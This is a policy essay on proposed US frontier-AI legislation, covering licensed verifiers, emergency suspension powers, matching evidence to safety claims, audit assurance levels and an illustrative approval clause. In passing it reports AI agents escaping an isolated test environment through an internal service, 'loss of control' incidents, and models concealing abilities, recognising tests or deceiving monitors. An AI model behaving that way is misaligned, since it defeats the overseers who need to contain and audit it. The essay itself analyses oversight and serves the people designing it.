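A serious argument for weighing benefits is that a fixed limit could keep a model that speeds up cancer research off the market because of a small risk, and people would die from the delay. The FDA's standard for medical devices weighs benefits against risks in almost the same words. But the patient who might be injured by a heart valve is also the one who needs it, and can refuse the operation. Many of the benefits of a frontier model go to its customers and shareholders, while people who die in a pandemic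 it helped cause may never have used it.

Device law also restricts the weighing of benefits against risks in three ways. The manufacturer must specify the intended use, the evidence must be scientifically valid, and the FDA can refuse approval. The FRONTIER Act includes the weighing but has no equivalent of the FDA's power to refuse approval, and it leaves most of the rules on evidence to the verifiers and a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. An "outweigh" test would be much safer with an upper limit on risk that no benefit could justify exceeding.

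### What a licensed verifier certifies

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safety measures. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assesses reach the acceptable level. The verifier then reports on each client at least every six months. It assesses the client's safety plan, management, monitoring and safeguards, including for models that the client uses only internally.

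The lead assessor signs a certificate with each report, confirming that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, and that the verifier was qualified, has no conflicts of interest and followed the regulations. The assessor does not certify that the model is safe, but the report must assess whether the safeguards are adequate, list any failures and recommend corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

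If the opinion is negative, the developer can keep selling the model unless the danger is imminent. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government, but none specifically for failing the "outweigh" test. The Under Secretary's regulations might require some corrections. The developer also has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report, so the prospect of public embarrassment would put pressure on it.

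A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the acceptable level, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but such a failure seems hard to establish, because the standard depends on the balance of two uncertain forecasts. Neither a catastrophe nor a year without one would prove whether the expected benefits were large enough, because unlikely events do happen.

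Other incentives are weaker. The developer chooses and pays the verifier, though the bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government report on whether verifiers are independent. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need "clear and convincing" evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. Unlike the original SB 813, the bill doesn't give a developer a legal defence for having passed verification. Gottheimer doubts that outside testers could replace government reviews, because the testers lack the capacity and the security clearances.

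The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If everyone used the time allowed, no developer would need a verifier until at least 18 months after the bill became law, and the first report could take another six months.

### Stopping a release on imminent danger

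Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that discovers such a risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft also requires an imminent threat of catastrophe before the government can block a release. This test is much narrower than the one in Amodei's June essay, which would let the government block a model whose risks were "unacceptable".

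The burden of proof here falls on the government. The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, but if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so deliberately could face up to ten years in prison.

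These protections answer a real complaint. The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary on an earlier draft of the legislation, warned about officials using powers that nobody designed for frontier AI and that give the company no due process. It is reasonable to require a government to justify shutting down a company's main product. The difficulty is that this is the bill's only power to stop a model because of the danger it poses. Combining it with the "outweigh" test gives three cases:

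| Finding about the model | What the bill allows |
|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh the risk | The developer carries on |
| Risk outweighs the benefits, but the danger is not imminent | The verifier recommends changes, and the developer responds |
| The danger is imminent | The Secretary can suspend the model |

The middle case would probably include many of the harms people fear most. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous on the day of its release, though an attack may be two years away. A capability evaluation can show what the model can do, but not that someone is about to use it for an attack. By the time investigators have evidence of a plot, thousands of people may have downloaded the model.

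The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger rather than the harm itself. Read literally, the definition makes a risk present as soon as the dangerous model exists, so the Secretary could act even if nobody will be hurt for years. A company's lawyers would reply that "imminent" must add something, or Congress wouldn't have used the word. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence on whether the risk or the harm has to be close.

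The emergency power covers internal use, so it could have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. The duty to report a loss of control within 72 hours might have mattered more, given the warning signs OpenAI staff saw in May. But the duty begins only when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe a serious incident has happened, and those signs had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage.

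### After the November elections

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends. On 2 December, states were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

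Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline on 19 November but not the full text. The wording of the safety test could therefore still change.

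The biggest announced change in the July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bar expressly covers any requirement that a developer get certified before releasing a model. California could not then pass a compulsory version of SB 813 or bring back a duty to give outsiders reasonable assurance. When Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June, Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned the states' floor "into a federal ceiling", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's outline would instead override only weaker state laws.

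Technology companies want one national standard because different state rules are expensive to follow. A federal floor would not give them one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that it would also raise the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state that required strict audits but allowed slower incident reports would be more protective in one respect and less protective in another.

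Any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump clearly doesn't want guardrails on AI, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. States may therefore act first. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

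## A workable rule: which evidence for which claim

A legislator who wants more than a published safety plan has to decide what evidence to require. A developer makes many separate claims about a system, and a regulator can ask for evidence that suits each one. No single kind of evidence works for every claim. For example, nobody can prove mathematically that a general-purpose model will never help a criminal.

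### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence to require | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A small component always follows a precise rule; for example, a server never installs an update without a valid signature | Mathematical proof | Tests of whatever the proof assumes |
| A common, countable failure stays below a set rate; for example, a bank's assistant misstates a card fee in fewer than one answer in 10,000 | Statistical tests: about 30,000 with no failures | A random sample of real requests, a frozen version and a reliable way to recognise failures |
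| The model can't do something dangerous | Capability tests with a safety margin | Testers who try at least as hard as the attackers in question would |
| The safeguards stop a certain kind of attacker | Adversarial tests | A stated level of skill, time and money; new tests after every change |
| The whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use | A safety case that joins the other evidence | A reviewer who reads the evidence and looks for reasons to reject it |
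| More people can have access | Staged release with a stopping rule | Only for harms that people can detect, stop and repair |

The signature check suits proof because its rule can be stated in one sentence and doesn't depend on how people behave. Proving it is also worth the effort, since an attacker who gets past the check could replace the model's filters. The proof wouldn't help if someone stole the signing key, so the safety case needs a separate claim about how the developer protects the key.

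OpenAI's July tests show why a safety case has to combine such claims. Engineers could have proved that the agents' only connection was to the internal service for installing software, but the agents got out through that service. A safety case would also have needed the claim that nobody could use the service for anything else, which testers could have checked by trying to misuse it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims, such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in this test", from claims that a model is safe enough. A claim that the model is safe enough also needs an argument that the prompts resemble what attackers will try, and that 94% is enough. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim the test set-up is meant to support. For instance, a test with the filters off can support a claim about the model's abilities but not one about the filters.

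Staged release is appropriate for errors a company can correct later, such as wrongly refusing a refund, but not for irreversible harms such as the theft of medical records.

### When two kinds of evidence conflict

A confirmed serious incident should prevail over a clean test record where the two conflict. The incident shows that the failure can happen, while a clean record could mean either that the system is safe or that the tests missed the failure.

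How much an incident disproves depends on the claim. One escape refutes a claim that agents can't leave a test environment, but a claim about a failure rate is harder to refute. Suppose three million clean tests support a limit of one failure in a million uses, and the system then fails once in its first 100,000 real uses. A system exactly at the limit would fail at least once in that many uses about 10% of the time, so the failure could be bad luck. It would fail twice or more only about 0.5% of the time.

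If the harm is serious, the regulator should still suspend the approval after the first failure and ask for an explanation. The tests may have differed from real use in some important way, in which case running more of them would repeat the mistake. If the investigation finds that the incident fell outside the claim, the regulator can restore the approval. The July break-in, for example, refuted OpenAI's claim of isolation but not a claim about the filters in its public products, which were off during the tests.

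Someone also has to confirm that the incident happened as reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". Until someone checks these allegations, they are a good reason for a regulator to demand the records, but not enough by themselves to cancel an approval.

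If an argument is weak, its weakness should count for more than the low risk calculated from it. The formula from Ord and colleagues shows that doubt about the argument can account for nearly all of the risk. In that case the developer needs to repair the argument, because a more precise calculation would not reduce the doubt.

If one team gets a model to carry out a dangerous task, that shows the model can do it, even if ten other teams fail. If a component breaks a rule that engineers have proved it follows, the specification, an assumption or the proof checker is wrong, and the regulator can't rely on the proof until someone finds out which.

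Reassuring evidence should sometimes prevail too. If a risk model predicts 50 serious incidents a year and reliable reports show none in two years, the model is wrong. But two years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence for or against a model that predicts one in a thousand years.

### What outside assessors can confirm

A regulator can apply these rules only if someone outside the company has seen the evidence. An assessor who sees only a model's outputs can show that it has a dangerous ability, but can't easily rule one out. Deeper access lets the assessor check more:

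- With the filters off, the assessor can see what the model would do if they failed.
- Test logs reveal whether the developer ran the tests it reports, and whether it left out bad results.
- With the model's parameters, the assessor can fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities and search its internal activity for signs that it recognises tests.
- Training records show whether the model earned rewards for cheating, and whether it had already seen the test questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed that overlap.
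- Interviews and decision records show whether staff followed the company's rules, and whether warnings reached the people in charge.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, turn this into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What assessors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
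| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs of several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; staff | Careless work; selective reporting of results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
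| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; all relevant staff and internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

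Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon.

In their example of an AAL-1 conclusion, assessors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That is much weaker than finding that the system can't, so a regulator shouldn't accept such a conclusion as evidence that a leading model lacks a capability.

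An accurate audit of one system can also miss risks elsewhere in the company. The public product may be well protected while staff use a riskier model internally or the parameters are easy to steal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

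Some assessors now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Mowshowitz reports that METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This access seems close to AAL-2 in depth, but each OpenAI project covers only part of the company.

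Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve these teams' members and choose which employees they speak to. It also reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the July incident had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

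Assessors should at least be free to say what they couldn't check. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has secured this right. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a way to apply their rule that a result nobody outside can review shouldn't support a release. Researchers who publish safety claims would list each claim with its scope and the evidence needed to check it, and state whether that evidence is public, confidential or closed to all outsiders. Reviewers would check that choice, since a company might call its evidence dangerous to avoid scrutiny. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but a regulator could require the same list from developers.

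### Who pays the assessor

Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

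Payment creates a conflict of interest even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition under the FRONTIER Act to reward good verifiers because developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones. Competition may reward speed, but developers may also avoid strict verifiers. The threat of losing a licence, which King also mentions, is a better safeguard.

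Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial ties and lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company. They discuss having insurers or a regulator-run fund pay assessors, but don't recommend a particular system because there is little evidence about which works best. Factories in Gujarat, India, chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an encouraging experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered.

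Large developers could afford a levy. A $1 million levy would be 0.02% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $5 billion.

### A model clause

The clause below fills in all eight parts of a testable claim about one harm, AI helping non-experts carry out cyberattacks. "The Office" is a hypothetical regulator, and the figures are illustrative.

1. A developer may not offer a frontier model to the public until the Office approves its claim about cyberattacks. Approval covers one system: the parameters, instructions, tools, filters and usage limits that the developer records before testing.
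2. A failure occurs when a person with no professional experience in computer security uses the system to take control of a network on the Office's private list of simulated hospitals and utilities. The person has $1,000 and 40 hours.
3. The claim covers online access by customers whose identity the developer has checked. It doesn't cover downloads.
4. The probability of failure may not exceed 5% per person.
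5. The evidence must support that limit with 95% confidence, and a safety case must explain why the result applies to real use.
6. Approval lasts six months, or until an event that suspends or cancels it.
7. The Office decides, after an AAL-2 assessment by an assessor whom it chooses and pays from a levy on developers.
8. The developer has the burden of proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, the Office must refuse. It has 60 days to decide, and the developer may not release the model in the meantime but can ask a court to order a decision.

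To test the claim, the Office could give 93 people the system and pass it if at most one succeeds. A system with a 5% failure probability would pass just under 5% of the time, while one with a 1% failure probability would pass about 76% of the time. At $50 an hour plus the $1,000 budget, the participants would cost about $280,000. The trial could finish within a few weeks because many people can attack simulated networks at once.

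A 5% limit is not strict, because if a thousand such people tried, up to 50 might succeed, at least against networks like the simulated ones. A 1% limit would need about 470 participants, which a frontier developer could afford. Legislators or the Office would have to choose the number, because testing can't determine how much risk is acceptable. The clause also covers only one kind of attacker. A regulator would need separate claims about professional criminals and hostile governments, and the model would have to meet all of them.

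King argues against writing technical standards into law, because they would soon be out of date. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid rules, because the value of a safety case lies in fitting the argument to the system. A legislature could meet both objections by putting the eight headings and the burden of proof in the statute, and leaving the figures and test methods to regulations that the Office can revise. Developers would still have to describe each test fully. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report should disclose, including the system, its tools, the methods and resources testers used to bring out its abilities, and their checks on the results.

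### Two submissions for an invented model

Alder 2 and its developer, Northgate, are invented. Northgate applies in March, and the Office refuses. It applies again in June and succeeds.

| | March: refused | June: approved |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model without the web browser that customers will get | The exact version that customers will get |
| Ability | "Cannot attack networks", because ten five-hour attempts failed | Northgate accepts that the model can attack networks, and relies on safeguards |
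| Trial | 20 people, with no successes | 93 people, with one success |
| Safeguards | A description of the filters | Proof that every answer passes through the filters; 300 hours of expert attacks on the final version without a way through |
| Risk argument | A calculated one-in-a-million yearly risk that leaves out stolen accounts | Covers stolen accounts, with tests of how quickly Northgate detects them |
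| Assessor | Northgate's choice, with access to outputs only | The Office's choice, with access to logs, staff and some of the model's internals |

The Office refused in March because the evidence didn't support the claim, although nobody had shown that Alder 2 was dangerous. None of the twenty people who tried succeeded, but that result is compatible with a failure probability of up to 14%, and they tested a version that customers would never use.

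The proof in June shows that no answer can bypass the filters, but not that the filters catch dangerous answers. The expert attacks and the trial test how well they do that. Northgate will want to block the method that the one successful participant used, but this changes the system. The Office could allow changes that only add restrictions, after a short retest.

These events would end or interrupt the approval:

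- Northgate changes the model, adds a tool, weakens a filter or raises a usage limit. The approval doesn't cover the new version.
- Someone steals the parameters or Northgate makes them downloadable. The approval ends, because the filters no longer protect anyone.
- An investigator confirms that a non-expert used Alder 2 in a real attack on a hospital or utility. The Office suspends the approval until Northgate explains why the safeguards failed.
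- Someone publishes a way past the safeguards and Northgate doesn't block it within 48 hours. The Office suspends the approval.
- Northgate hides an incident or refuses the assessor access. The approval ends, because the Office can no longer trust the rest of the evidence.

### Is a standard that nobody can meet a ban?

Northgate could meet this standard, but no developer knows how to prove that Alder 2 will never help an attacker. Critics can fairly call a requirement for such proof a disguised ban. Legislators could vote for it as a safety test without having to defend a prohibition, and developers could spend years gathering evidence that would never be enough. People would also lose whatever good the model might have done.

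A sudden refusal can be disruptive even when brief. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls after researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight and restored access two weeks later, according to TechCentral. The company said that less capable rival models could do the same things and that the negotiation had no rules or protocol. With a published standard, both sides would at least have known what evidence mattered.

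Others accept a ban on the most dangerous systems and think legislators should say so openly, as Sanders and Casar do for superintelligence. On this view, if nobody can show that a system is safe, there is reason not to build it, and no company is entitled to a test it can pass. An open ban lets voters judge the policy as a ban, but it still needs a clear definition of the prohibited systems, which the Sanders-Casar bill lacks.

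A third group worries that a standard most developers can meet will give false comfort. Customers may trust a certificate without reading its limits, and officials may stop looking for danger once they have one. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case and still crashed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a related criticism of voluntary schemes. TechCentral quotes him as saying that without compulsion, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

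Much of this dispute turns on two costs: the cost of approving a system that is too dangerous, and the cost of refusing one that is acceptably safe. Let p be the chance, given all the evidence, that the system is too dangerous. Approval has the lower expected cost if

p × (cost of wrongly approving) < (1 − p) × (cost of wrongly refusing)

Suppose that p is 2% and wrongly refusing the system would cost $1 billion in lost benefits.

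| Cost of wrongly approving | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Better decision | Highest p at which to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $200 million | $980 million | Approve | About 9% |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $980 million | Refuse | About 0.1% |

The evidence is equally strong in both rows, but it is good enough only in the first. If wrongly approving a system would be a million times worse than wrongly refusing it, a regulator should approve only if p is below about one in a million. No available evidence could justify that much confidence in a general-purpose model, so the regulator would have to refuse every application.

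People can reasonably disagree about how much harm a wrong refusal or a wrong approval does. A refusal often causes only a delay, because the developer can return with better evidence, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. But refusing a model prevents less harm if a foreign competitor is about to release a similar one. The developer bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal and the public bears most of the harm from a wrong approval, which is a good reason not to let the developer decide. Brundage and colleagues see a similar disagreement over which companies need audits, since some people would rather tolerate unnecessary audits and others would rather risk missing a dangerous company.

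If an AI system could help non-experts carry out cyberattacks, the potential harm probably justifies a demanding standard that a careful developer can meet. For a system that could permanently escape human control, the same reasoning may lead to a standard so strict that it amounts to a ban. In that case, legislators should call it a ban and state what evidence would end it.
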